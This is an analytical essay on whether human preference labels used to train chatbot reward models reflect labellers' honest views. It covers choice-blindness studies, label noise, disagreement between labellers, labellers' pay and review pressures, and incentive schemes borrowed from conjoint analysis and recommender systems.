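In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly switch what a person chose and see whether they notice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this on preference labelling with 50 people from Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies. Each participant made 20 comparisons between short chatbot responses and had to explain half of their choices. Four times, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labelled it as their choice. Participants pointed out the switch in only 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never did. In the original experiment, with photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps at the time.

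One participant chose a response that used the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is associated with the morning star. After the swap, the same person praised a response that called Lucifer itself a planet, describing it as specific and accurate.

Participants chose before the swap, so their original choices may still have meant something. In 69 of the 200 cases, their explanations fitted the response they had really chosen, even though they raised no objection. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match to either response. Some people may have noticed the swap and assumed they had misclicked, since nine participants who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also showed only one response, whereas professional labelling tools often keep both on screen.

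The experiment is better evidence against relying on written explanations. In 42 cases, about a fifth of the total, people gave reasons drawn from a response they had rejected seconds or minutes earlier. Projects such as HelpSteer3 ask labellers to justify each preference in a sentence or two, but a fluent justification is evidently weak proof that the labeller held that opinion when she chose.

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by reversing some of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of a small model's training labels were wrong, or 33% of a larger model's. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the preferred response higher, barely changed. The small model lost 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 with 30% reversed.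 A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

Errors on close comparisons did the most harm. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This is worrying if people are also least sure of their opinions on close comparisons. But the test probably exaggerates the harm from non-attitudes, because Wu reversed every label in the group, while a labeller without an opinion will pick the wrong side only about half the time.

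### How far labellers agree, and why they don't

Labellers agree much more often than they would by chance, but they still often disagree, as InstructGPT's labellers did. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three labellers each chose among four possible answers. All three agreed on 39% of items, compared with 6% expected from guessing, and all three gave different answers on 8%.

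Much of the disagreement between labellers is about taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Leaving aside pairs where people expressed only ties or slight preferences, they found labellers on opposite sides in 39% of one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% of the other, HelpSteer2. They sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, whereas errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. These figures are rough because the researchers agreed only moderately about the causes. In one example, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, and people could sincerely prefer either the 356-word response, which listed considerations, or the 53-word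 one.

Some datasets have very high agreement because of how their makers select labels. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.89 for HelpSteer3, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and threw out pairs where even those three were far apart. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), the contractor also removed labels from people who consistently disagreed with the others. When Zhang and colleagues put the high-disagreement pairs back into HelpSteer2, they got a score of 0.39. This kind of filtering removes honest labels from people with unusual tastes along with careless work.

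Experts don't necessarily agree with each other. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses to mental health prompts after a 90-minute training session. Overall, only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the responses. The psychiatrists disagreed most about how well a response made its limits clear. One gave 170 responses a 4 out of 5 on this question, and another gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist reported giving high marks only when the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

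Both markers were apparently reporting their real views, and an average of 3 would represent neither of them. Pairwise labels would hide some of this disagreement, because a strict marker and a lenient one can still prefer the same response. The disagreement would remain when one response includes the reminder and the other is better in some other way.

### Beliefs about the model

Labellers with the same values can also disagree because they expect different things from the model they are training. For example, a self-driving car might have a choice between a short route along a cliff and a long one inland. The short route is better if the car never slips, but the long one is better if it sometimes does.

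Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with videos from a driving simulator. Some participants first saw a car drive well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. Each group had 46 people after exclusions for inattention and to balance the groups. Those who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving.

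The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash was 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis used only answers in which participants reported extremely high confidence.

Something similar could happen with chatbots, although driving clips are only indirect evidence of this. A labeller who thinks a model often invents sources might prefer a hedged answer to a confident one, even if both are correct. If her belief is out of date, an incentive for honesty will make her label reflect her preference more faithfully, but it won't make the label more useful. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about the model's known limitations, or showing them its recent behaviour as training proceeds.

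### Honesty is different from agreement, consistency and accuracy

All three are easier to measure than honesty, and each can come apart from it in both directions.

| Property | Honest labels that lack it | Dishonest labels that have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement | Two psychiatrists apply different standards to the same response. | A whole team marks down disclaimers because everyone has heard that reviewers dislike them. |
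| Consistency | A person finds a neutral answer balanced on Monday and evasive on Thursday. | A labeller hides her liking for warm answers every time, to please a reviewer. |
| Accuracy | A labeller who thinks Jacob Zuma is still president picks the answer that names him. | The same labeller picks Cyril Ramaphosa because she guesses that the project wants the longer answer. |

Projects tend to reward whichever of these they can measure. Paying labellers for matching each other rewards agreement, which is a problem when tastes differ. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies a test of consistency in which labellers see the same item twice. Gold questions, whose answers are set in advance, test accuracy when there is a correct answer and agreement with the designers when there isn't.

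### Which comparisons leave something to reveal

Most of the evidence against stable preferences comes from difficult or trivial material, but many comparisons are neither. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that choosing between two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract political question, and that labellers probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. For example, a labeller who knows that Ramaphosa is South Africa's president will presumably still choose the answer that names him if asked again next week.

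An honesty incentive adds little when a comparison is clear. People may still misreport or click without reading, but a project can catch this fairly cheaply by mixing in gold questions. Incentives can't reveal much about a greeting either, because people may have no opinion about it. Developers sometimes make comparisons close on purpose. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) discarded weaker research reports and had experts compare the two best on each topic, since an obvious choice teaches a model less. On such pairs, an incentive might persuade people to read more carefully and form a view, which is valuable, but it would improve effort more than honesty.

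An incentive for honesty is most useful when labellers already have a settled view, the project wants that view, and nobody can check it against a correct answer. Likely examples include preferences about an answer's length, technical level and formatting, and about when a chatbot should refuse a request. Professional judgements also qualify, such as whether a chatbot should remind a distressed user that it isn't a therapist. It is uncertain how stable these preferences are, and a retest of ten people after three days is weak evidence either way. The sourdough labeller may well have a settled preference for warmth, but an incentive to reveal it would help only if the project wanted her taste rather than her reading of its guidelines.

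## How labellers are paid and judged, compared with the people in Boomerang

The social pressure that Boomerang countered is weak in preference labelling, because labellers rate chatbot responses and there is no worker who might complain or lose pay over a bad rating. Labellers face other pressures, mostly from the companies that pay them and the reviewers who check their work.

### What labellers earn

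Most data workers earn far less than recruitment advertisements suggest. The 160 US data workers surveyed for the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) reported median pay of 15 dollars an hour. Recruiters were offering attorneys 400 dollars an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS, and the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives an even higher figure. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler writes in *I Work in Hollywood* that she heard about the work from a Facebook comment promising writers 150 dollars an hour.

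Most contractors must be paid much less than the top hourly rates, work only a few hours a day, or both. In autumn 2025 Mercor, which places professionals with AI developers, said it paid its roughly 30,000 contractors over 1.5 million dollars a day, according to Business Insider. That is about 50 dollars each. By August 2026 the total had passed 4 million dollars a day for 30,000 contractors, or about 133 dollars each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). An attorney on 400 dollars an hour would earn that in 20 minutes.

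Unpaid time lowers the real rate further. In the union's survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone who works the survey's median of 29 paid hours at 15 dollars an hour, and waits another eight hours unpaid, earns less than 12 dollars per hour at the computer. Training can be unpaid too. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the sociologist Milagros Miceli argues that companies present training as a qualification, and so as a benefit in itself, although the skills are mostly useless outside the project.

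These survey figures are only a rough guide to preference labelling. A union has an interest in documenting bad conditions, and the survey covered data work in general, including jobs such as rating search results.

Workers paid by the hour can still have a reason to rush, because some companies limit the time they will pay for on each task. A contractor who wrote about the work for The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, initially had up to three hours for each multi-turn task, timed from the moment it began. Anyone who ran out of time before submitting could lose the pay for the whole task, so some workers looked for the images they needed before starting, unpaid.

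A limit like this makes an hourly contract work like a flat fee. Suppose a project pays 30 dollars an hour for at most 20 minutes per comparison. A labeller who needs half an hour to read two long responses still gets 10 dollars, so her real rate drops to 20 dollars an hour. If the project pays nothing for late work, she gets nothing for that comparison.

According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, US crowdsourcing platforms generally pay when a worker submits, while Chinese platforms often pay only after someone has checked the work against preset standards. If the checker dislikes an answer, a labeller who is paid after the check can lose her pay for that work, while one who is paid on submission mainly risks losing future work.

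### Who checks the labels

Labellers usually work through a vendor rather than directly with the AI developer. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the companies that find and manage workers for developers such as OpenAI and Meta. Nieman Lab found journalists who had turned to Outlier, which Scale AI owns, because staff jobs and freelance assignments were disappearing.

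To build HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's open dataset, Wang and colleagues used two vendors, Scale AI for the general, science and coding comparisons and Translated for the multilingual ones. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Science labellers needed a relevant degree and coding labellers needed experience as software engineers. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

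OpenAI's process is less public, but Cox (2026) describes part of it in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, using internal documents. Hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. For each conversation, a contractor summarises what she thinks the user wants, then rates and critiques a set of responses. According to an instruction guide, an excellent response has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style.

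NVIDIA's guidelines, by contrast, warn against unnecessary information. The labeller who preferred the sympathetic answer about sourdough might therefore be right on one project and wrong on the next for the same choice. If she works through several vendors, she has to keep track of what each one wants.

Reviewers, who are often contractors themselves, judge whether a labeller has succeeded. At the company where the Spinoff contributor worked, reviewers checked every task before it went to the client. The company tracked each worker's quality and speed, and threatened to remove people whose scores fell too low.

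Such scores have no common standard. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, cites an analysis of 591 language datasets that found inconsistent quality control. He also warns against treating agreement between labellers as an absolute measure of quality.

### The labeller beside Boomerang's raters

In Boomerang, requesters and workers judged each other, and the person being judged could respond. A paid labeller judges text, and someone else judges her work. A chatbot user also judges text, but normally has no supervisor.

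| | Boomerang's requester | Boomerang's worker | Paid labeller | Chatbot user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom or what they judge | Workers who did her tasks | Requesters whose tasks she did | Responses to someone else's prompt | Responses to her own prompt |
| Who can retaliate | A worker, by complaining or giving her a bad rating | A requester, by rejecting her work or giving her a bad rating | A reviewer or vendor, by marking her down or removing her | Nobody, in normal use |
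| What an honest answer gains them | Earlier access to her next project for the workers she likes | A feed with the requesters she likes at the top | Nothing directly, unless the reviewer agrees | Perhaps a slightly better chatbot later, shared with everyone else |
| How long they stay | As long as she has projects to post | As long as the tasks are worth doing | Sometimes only days on a project, sometimes months | Possibly years, if the product remains useful |

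Boomerang's raters had a reason to distort their ratings and a reason to give honest ones. Paid labellers also have a reason to distort their ratings, but little reason to be honest. Chatbot users have little reason to lie, since nobody grades their answers, but each answer affects the finished model so little that they also have little reason to think hard about it.

### Too little time to read

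Pressure to work quickly is the best-documented pressure on labellers, though most of the evidence is about working conditions. In the Communications Workers of America survey, more than half of the workers who were given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Among all respondents, 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

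Workers also described the pressure to a journalist who interviewed more than 30 people in the industry for the ifeng feature about Mercor. When new tasks appeared, people dropped whatever they were doing to claim some before none were left. One man, afraid of losing his place, turned off the time-tracking software while he read the instructions, unpaid, so that he would appear faster. This protected the quality of his work but hid from the company how long it really took.

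A reward for honesty would improve a tired labeller's answers only if it made her read more, and giving her enough time might do that more cheaply.

It is hard to estimate the share of bad labels from these accounts. Workers who feel rushed can still choose the better response, especially when the difference is obvious, and workers with plenty of time may skim because they are bored. A direct test, which worker surveys and interviews can't provide, would give similar labellers the same comparisons under different time limits and measure how often their choices matched those of people with no limit.

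### Guessing what the reviewer wants

Labellers might also give the answer they expect a reviewer to approve. Recall the labeller who thinks GPT-4's answer about South Africa is better but has heard that reviewers mark down disclaimers. Her expected gain from choosing the other answer is roughly

q × (a₂ − a₁) × L

where q is the chance that a reviewer checks the label, a₁ and a₂ are the chances that the reviewer approves the honest and the dishonest choice, and L is what a bad mark costs her in future work. Suppose reviewers check one label in ten. She thinks that they would approve the honest choice 60% of the time and the other one 90% of the time, and that a bad mark costs her 50 dollars on average. Misreporting is then worth 0.1 × 0.3 × 50, or 1.50 dollars per comparison.

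That is not much, but there may be nothing to offset it. An employer who lies about a freelancer gives up some benefit from telling the truth, while a labeller who lies gives up only the satisfaction of having been honest. Even a slight suspicion about a reviewer's taste could therefore change her answer.

When labellers are supposed to apply a project's guidelines, a bad mark from a reviewer who understands the guidelines better can teach a labeller to do the job properly. Pressure to satisfy the reviewer becomes harmful when the reviewer has misread the guidelines or is enforcing a personal taste, or when labellers were supposed to give their own preferences.

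Vague instructions make it harder for a labeller to know which situation she is in. A television producer in the ifeng feature complained that workers who asked for guidance might be sent a picture of a corgi captioned "Use your judgment", even though they could be fired for judging badly. Workers in that position have good reason to look for clues about what has pleased reviewers before.

HelpSteer3 contains a hint that vendors can influence how people answer. Labellers could call a response slightly better, better or much better than the alternative. In the three parts of the dataset that Scale AI handled, about 32,000 comparisons, the combined judgements clustered around "better" for one response or the other. In the roughly 8,000 comparisons that Translated handled, they clustered around a near tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI might "explicitly or implicitly" train people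 to give stronger judgements.

They also offer an innocent explanation. The multilingual prompts came from an older collection and may have been easier, which would leave less difference between the responses. The two vendors also had different people working in different languages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of management. Even if Scale AI did encourage strong judgements, that would change how strong a preference people reported, but not necessarily which response they chose.

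This evidence is weak, but the pressure could matter a great deal. A project could measure it by telling a random half of its labellers that a reviewer prefers short answers, then comparing their paid choices with choices they make after the reviewing has ended. Boomerang's researchers made a similar comparison with ratings.

### Letting a chatbot choose

Some labellers ask a language model for an opinion instead of forming their own. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that companies had fired people for this. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". According to an internal document, these projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

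Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. Such firings show that the practice exists but not how common it is. "Tons" might mean 1% of a large workforce or 20%, and reviewers catch only the cases they recognise.

Reviewers can probably detect chatbot use much more easily in written work than in preference labels. The reviewers in Cox's account look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, and unusually fast work. They are not allowed to use automatic AI detectors, which the instructions call unreliable, or to tell a worker what raised their suspicion. A critique pasted from a chatbot contains many clues, but a choice between two responses contains almost none. A labeller can hide the most obvious one, unusual speed, by waiting a few minutes before clicking. Requiring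 a written reason may help a little, but the labeller can write her own justification for a chatbot's choice.

Time pressure explains some of this behaviour. A retail specialist in the ifeng feature was hired to write prompts that a model couldn't answer. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half, and she turned to chatbots for help. One of Cox's contractors, who had lost the job for using AI, said they needed "a little boost" and took no joy in the work. More time might have helped the specialist, but perhaps not the contractor.

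A label copied from a chatbot might still pick the better response, but the developer has paid for a human opinion and received a model's, which it could have bought directly for much less. The label also carries the model's biases. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, for example, tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond similarly.

### Wrong answers on purpose

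Another of Cox's sources, who had worked on models for several companies, sometimes deliberately misreported which response was best, choosing the worst one to sabotage the training. At other times the source chose at random.

This is one anonymous person's account, and it doesn't show how many others do the same. The resentment has an obvious source, though. In the union's survey, 52% of workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed it would replace their own. Most people who think so presumably still do the job properly, because they need the money or take pride in their work. But the promise of a better model would hardly persuade a resentful labeller to answer honestly, and the threat of removal would worry her only if reviewers could tell her choices from honest disagreement.

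### How long labellers stay

Boomerang relies on people staying long enough for their ratings to affect them, but many labellers don't stay on a project for long. Fowler wrote, in a passage quoted by Longreads, that companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026, and that each time she lost access to the work without warning. The writer in the ifeng feature said her first Mercor project was paused two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it within the week.

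Larger groups can lose their work together. In November 2025 Business Insider reported that a Mercor project for Meta had ended unexpectedly. Contractors' tasks on the project had included ranking models' outputs. Mercor replied that it had been clear throughout that the work was temporary. According to the ifeng feature, thousands of people lost work that month on a Meta project that paid $21 an hour, and were then invited to do the same job for $16.

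These interruptions partly follow from how developers buy data. A developer that finds a weakness in its model orders a batch of work from a vendor, then stops to see whether the new data has helped. It may next want a different kind of data, or none at all. Because the vendor gets little notice, it keeps a large pool of contractors waiting without promising them work. Vendors can also close. Perrigo (2026), in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, reports that Sama, a data-labelling company, was closing down and selling its assets.

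Press accounts probably overrepresent people with bad experiences, but HelpSteer3 is a more neutral source. Its 40,476 comparisons have three to five labels each, which makes roughly 120,000 to 200,000 labels, or an average of about 19 to 32 for each of just over 6,400 people. At ten minutes per comparison, the average labeller spent less than one working day on the published comparisons. Some people must have done far more, and others will have worked on comparisons that NVIDIA later discarded. Still, a consequence that took several weeks to arrive would have come too late to affect many of them.

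People often stay in labelling work longer than they stay on any one project. Several of the journalists who spoke to Nieman Lab were using Outlier to supplement their income or replace their work in journalism. A vendor could in principle let a labeller's record on one project have consequences for her on the next. That would give her a reason to protect her standing with the vendor, but it would not bring her back into contact with the model she had helped to train. Vendors often hide the client behind a codename, so she may never learn which model it was.

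Abrupt removals are also harder to learn from. Boomerang's interface showed requesters the effect of each rating as they chose it. Workers on Surge AI's platform, by contrast, told the ifeng journalist that they had found their dashboards empty. A labeller in that position can't tell whether she lost her place because of careless labels, one reviewer's taste or a client's change of plan. If she gets another project, she may be more cautious but no more honest.

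### The consequence passes through a reviewer

The present system is a little like Boomerang, in that labellers' access to work already depends on their labels. But a Boomerang requester who overrates a worker ends up worse off by her own standards, while a labeller who picks a response she dislikes loses nothing as long as the reviewer approves. Because the consequences depend on the reviewer's judgement rather than her own, the threat of removal can push her towards the truth only as far as the reviewer already knows it.

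In this respect a labeller is more like the workers whom Boomerang's requesters rated than like the requesters. The reviewer is more like a requester, because she judges a person who may complain and she might feel guilty about costing that person an income. If her scores decided whose work she had to check the following week, she would have the same reason to score candidly as a requester in Boomerang. Vendors might then get better at choosing labellers, but the labellers would still be trying to please the reviewer.

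## Letting labellers live with the responses they choose

A label could affect the labeller directly, without a reviewer, by changing the responses the model gives her next. This would be the closest preference labelling could come to Boomerang, in which a requester who overrated a bad worker got more of that worker's output. Similarly, a labeller who chose a response she disliked would get more responses like it. For this to work, she has to use the model again, and honest labels have to get her better responses than dishonest ones would.

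In the weakest version, labellers live with the response they choose only for the rest of a conversation. A stronger version uses a person's labels to adapt a model to her. The strongest relies on people who asked the question because they need the answer.

### The chosen response continues the conversation

Anthropic used the weakest version to collect data for its early assistant, as *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes. Crowd workers chatted with a model about any text-based task. At each turn, they saw two responses and picked one, and the conversation continued from the response they picked. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, so a worker who picked a muddled response usually had to deal with it in her next message.

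Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used a similar rule with 1,500 people in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. A participant opened a conversation, and up to four models answered. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the model with the highest score supplied all the later responses. If models tied for first, the software picked one at random. The tie rule discourages inflated scores much as Boomerang does, because someone who gives both a good model and a mediocre one full marks has an even chance of getting the mediocre one.

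Labellers face the consequence of their choice within seconds, which is an advantage over Boomerang, but the consequence is small. PRISM's participants had to continue for only one more turn, and the average conversation lasted 3.4 turns. They earned £9 an hour whichever model they got, and probably few of them needed the answers for anything.

A worker who doesn't need the answer may even prefer a worse one. Most of Anthropic's data came from Mechanical Turk, where workers are normally paid per task, so they may favour a response that ends with an easy question because it makes the next message quicker to write. In a separate part of the project, Anthropic asked workers to provoke harmful responses and pick the more harmful of each pair. Picking that response helped them with the assignment, whatever they privately thought of it. Anthropic's researchers later concluded that steering these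 conversations towards harm had made it difficult to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

Both projects applied the rule to everyone, so neither can show whether it made labels more honest. Anthropic's crowd workers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, but they used their own definitions of "helpful".

### Labels that shape the labeller's own assistant

In a pooled reward model, one person's label has almost no effect on the responses she gets later. Anthropic's helpfulness data, for example, contained about 118,000 comparisons. A personalised reward model, which is fit to one person's answers and used to serve her, may have only a handful of comparisons. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests such models on 1,287 PRISM participants, who had an average of six conversations each, and uses half of each person's data for fitting. Each conversation used for fitting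 is therefore about a third of the data the model has on that person.

Some systems don't ask for labels. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes one that summarises each user's past conversations in a short profile, which might record that she likes answers with statistics. For a new request, the language model writes several candidate responses, and a reward model scores them using the profile. Training then makes the language model more likely to write the responses that score best for that user.

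A personalised model gives people a reason to be honest only if their labels steer it, and *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) found that they may not. The researchers studied reward models that read a user's earlier comparisons before scoring a new response. Reversing the labels, so that the comparisons described someone with the opposite tastes, barely changed the scores. The models used what the comparisons were about but were largely insensitive to which response the user had preferred. Such a model might learn that the sourdough labeller asks about bread, but treat her the same whether she picked the warm response or the terse one. She would then lose nothing by misreporting her preferences. The researchers' remedy is to train the model further on the user's own comparisons before it scores anything for her.

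The usual test of a personalised model is how well it predicts unseen labels from the same person. This test would not expose consistent misreports, because a model can predict them perfectly and still serve the person badly.

### Users who need the answer

A user knows what she meant by her question and has to live with the answer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that this makes users better judges than hired labellers, who may know nothing about the topic. But users have no particular reason to label carefully, and a company can't check their work in the usual ways, by inserting test questions with known answers into a private conversation or making a user judge the same pair of responses twice.

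Users also have less at stake than it seems. When ChatGPT shows users two answers side by side, they can read both, use the better one, and mark either as preferred. Their choice affects them only if it changes the rest of the conversation or a model adapted to them.

Cai and Li don't try to raise the stake. They estimate which users are paying attention, so that a developer can discard the labels of those who aren't. For each question, one response comes from a stronger model, A, and the other from a weaker model, B. An attentive user should prefer A more often than not, while someone clicking at random will pick each about half the time. In their model of users' behaviour,

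P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

where μ is the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks A 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62%, and a random clicker 50%. An algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness is spread across users, estimates each user's attentiveness from her choices, then uses those estimates to improve the guess. It repeats these steps until the numbers settle.

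The researchers tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. An existing reward model supplied the judgements an attentive user would make, and the simulation replaced some of them with coin tosses. The researchers then trained a language model on the labels, with and without those from the least attentive fifth of users, and measured how often its responses beat those of the untrained model.

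| Models that wrote the two responses | μ | Win rate, all users' labels | Win rate, after filtering by estimated attentiveness | Win rate, after filtering by true attentiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B and the much smaller Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering had no effect when both responses came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then pick each side equally often. In the main tests, which paired Qwen 7B with Qwen 0.5B on two sets of prompts, filtering added one to six percentage points.

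These gains might not carry over to real people. The simulated users behaved exactly as the method assumes, and their preferences all came from one reward model. A real user might read closely and honestly prefer the weaker model's shorter answers half the time, and the algorithm couldn't distinguish her from someone choosing at random. Cai and Li acknowledge a version of this problem, in which an attentive user who prefers A 60% of the time produces the same pattern as a mostly careless one (η = 0.2) who would always prefer A if she looked. To tell them apart, they assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, though they suggest grouping users by topic where it isn't.

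The method also needs many comparisons per person, but chatbots show users such comparisons only occasionally. With 50 comparisons and μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user picks A about 37 times and a mostly careless one about 27 times. With ten, the expected counts are about seven for the attentive user and five or six for the careless one, so the careless user would often pick A more times by chance.

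Even when filtering works, it identifies attentive users, who aren't necessarily honest. A user could easily pass by reading both answers and then clicking the one she thinks she ought to prefer. Cai and Li suggest that companies might reward attentive feedback with credit points or badges. These would reward users for being estimated as attentive, but wouldn't improve the answers they receive.

### Do people choose more truthfully when they get what they choose?

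The best evidence that they do comes from market research. In conjoint analysis, people choose repeatedly between versions of a product that differ in features and price, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature matters to them. The choices are usually hypothetical, so participants are in much the same position as a paid labeller. In the incentive-aligned form, they may receive a product that depends on their answers.

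In *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis* (2005), Ding, Grewal and Liechty ran a study in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. Some people made hypothetical choices between dinner specials, while others made choices they would have to live with. The second group's answers better predicted choices not used to fit the statistical model. A second study, with snacks, confirmed the result.

Later research suggests that the benefit is moderate. *Incentive alignment in conjoint analysis* (Schramm, 2025) combined 134 results from 34 articles, covering 12,980 people. Incentives raised the rate of correct predictions by 12%, which would turn 50 correct predictions in 100 into 56. They helped more when people had a higher chance of receiving the product, and more with durable goods and services than with goods that are used up quickly.

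Wlömert and Eggers, in *Predicting New Service Adoption with Conjoint Analysis*, studied 2,679 music consumers before a new service launched. The incentive-aligned answers better predicted who had adopted it five months after the launch. Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, estimated an average gap of 21% between what people say they would pay when they have no stake in the answer and what they really would pay.

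As with Boomerang's workers, some of the improvement in predictions may come from people thinking harder rather than answering more honestly. *A new meta-analysis published in Marketing Letters*, a notice from Schramm's university, OVGU, attributes the problem with hypothetical choices to a lack of mental effort.

Market researchers can also give people a stake in their answers without making every version of a product. Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, needed only one real version of an iPod package. His method uses a person's answers to estimate how much that version is worth to her, then draws a random price. If the price is below the estimate, she buys the package at that price. This works like the second-price auction in which Ana bid for a lamp, with the random price replacing the highest rival bid.

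*A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* describes an easier method for cases where several real versions exist. A statistical model infers how a person would rank them, and that ranking determines what she receives. A personalised reward model works similarly when it uses a person's labels to select the responses she gets. In both cases, answering honestly benefits her only if the model correctly infers her preferences from those answers.

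### Answering for the algorithm

Gaikwad and colleagues cited recommender systems as an example of the kind of design they wanted, reasoning that users who give dishonest feedback only get worse recommendations. Later research suggests that dishonest feedback can sometimes get users better recommendations.

In the music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues, people who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average than those who didn't. The increase was larger among frequent users of Spotify and similar services (4.7) than among occasional users (1.5), as one would expect if people respond to what they stand to gain. The extra feedback can still be honest, for example when someone who normally enjoys songs without pressing anything starts pressing the like button. The researchers didn't collect participants' private opinions of each song, so we can't tell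 from the counts how many likes were insincere.

The participants' own accounts are clearer. One hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a "like" anyway to get more punk, saying "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". It is hard to say how common this is. The estimate that nearly half of participants use such tactics on real platforms is based on written answers that ChatGPT sorted in ten separate sessions, and the share varied a lot between sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

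The Blink-182 fan misreported an opinion of one song to convey a true opinion of a genre. Boomerang gives people little reason to do this, because a requester's rating of a worker brings back that same worker. A recommender brings back things similar to what the user liked, and a personalised reward model would do the same. With these systems, people have to consider what the system will infer from an answer as well as whether the answer is true.

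*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows how users can distort their feedback to influence later recommendations, even when the platform's goals match theirs exactly. In the paper's mathematical model, a recommender fixes its rule in advance, observes what a new user consumes, and then chooses content for her. Users exaggerate whatever distinguishes them from others. For example, a person with unusual tastes may skip popular videos she would enjoy because watching them would make her tastes look typical. In the paper's survey about TikTok, nearly 60% of respondents said they actively tried to shape their feeds.

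The same thing could happen with preference labels. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot about code 80% of the time and about baking 20% of the time. She likes terse answers about code and warm ones about baking, and she is comparing two answers about bread. If the personalised model learns a single style from her labels, choosing the terse answer will get her the style she wants on 80% of her future questions, compared with 20% for the warm one, so she does best by misreporting her preference. If the model learns a separate style for each topic, she does best by being honest. Her choice therefore depends on how she thinks the model learns, and she may be wrong about that.

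Haupt and colleagues propose an "automatic incognito mode", in which the platform tells users that it won't base recommendations on content that nearly everyone likes. A chatbot could similarly let the programmer mark a preference as applying only to the current question. Such controls matter because a lot of steering is honest, and people who can say directly what they want more of have less need to send false signals. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) lists tactics such as tapping "Not interested" and blocking keywords, as well as ignoring content one likes.

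Perhaps most people wouldn't bother to strategise. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will mostly pick whatever they prefer at that moment, and argues that better communication between users and recommenders would give them even less reason to manipulate the system. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, but it is plausible for chatbots, where few people have any theory about what a click does. However, a developer who wanted labels to have consequences would have to tell people about those consequences, which would give them a reason to start working out what their clicks do.

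### An honest label can make the shared model worse

A woman who wants to open a café asks a chatbot about her business plan and gets two responses. One praises her vision and suggests names. The other warns her that she has forgotten to budget for rent in the months before opening. She prefers the praise, but when the chatbot asks which she likes better, she clicks the warning because she feels she ought to want criticism.

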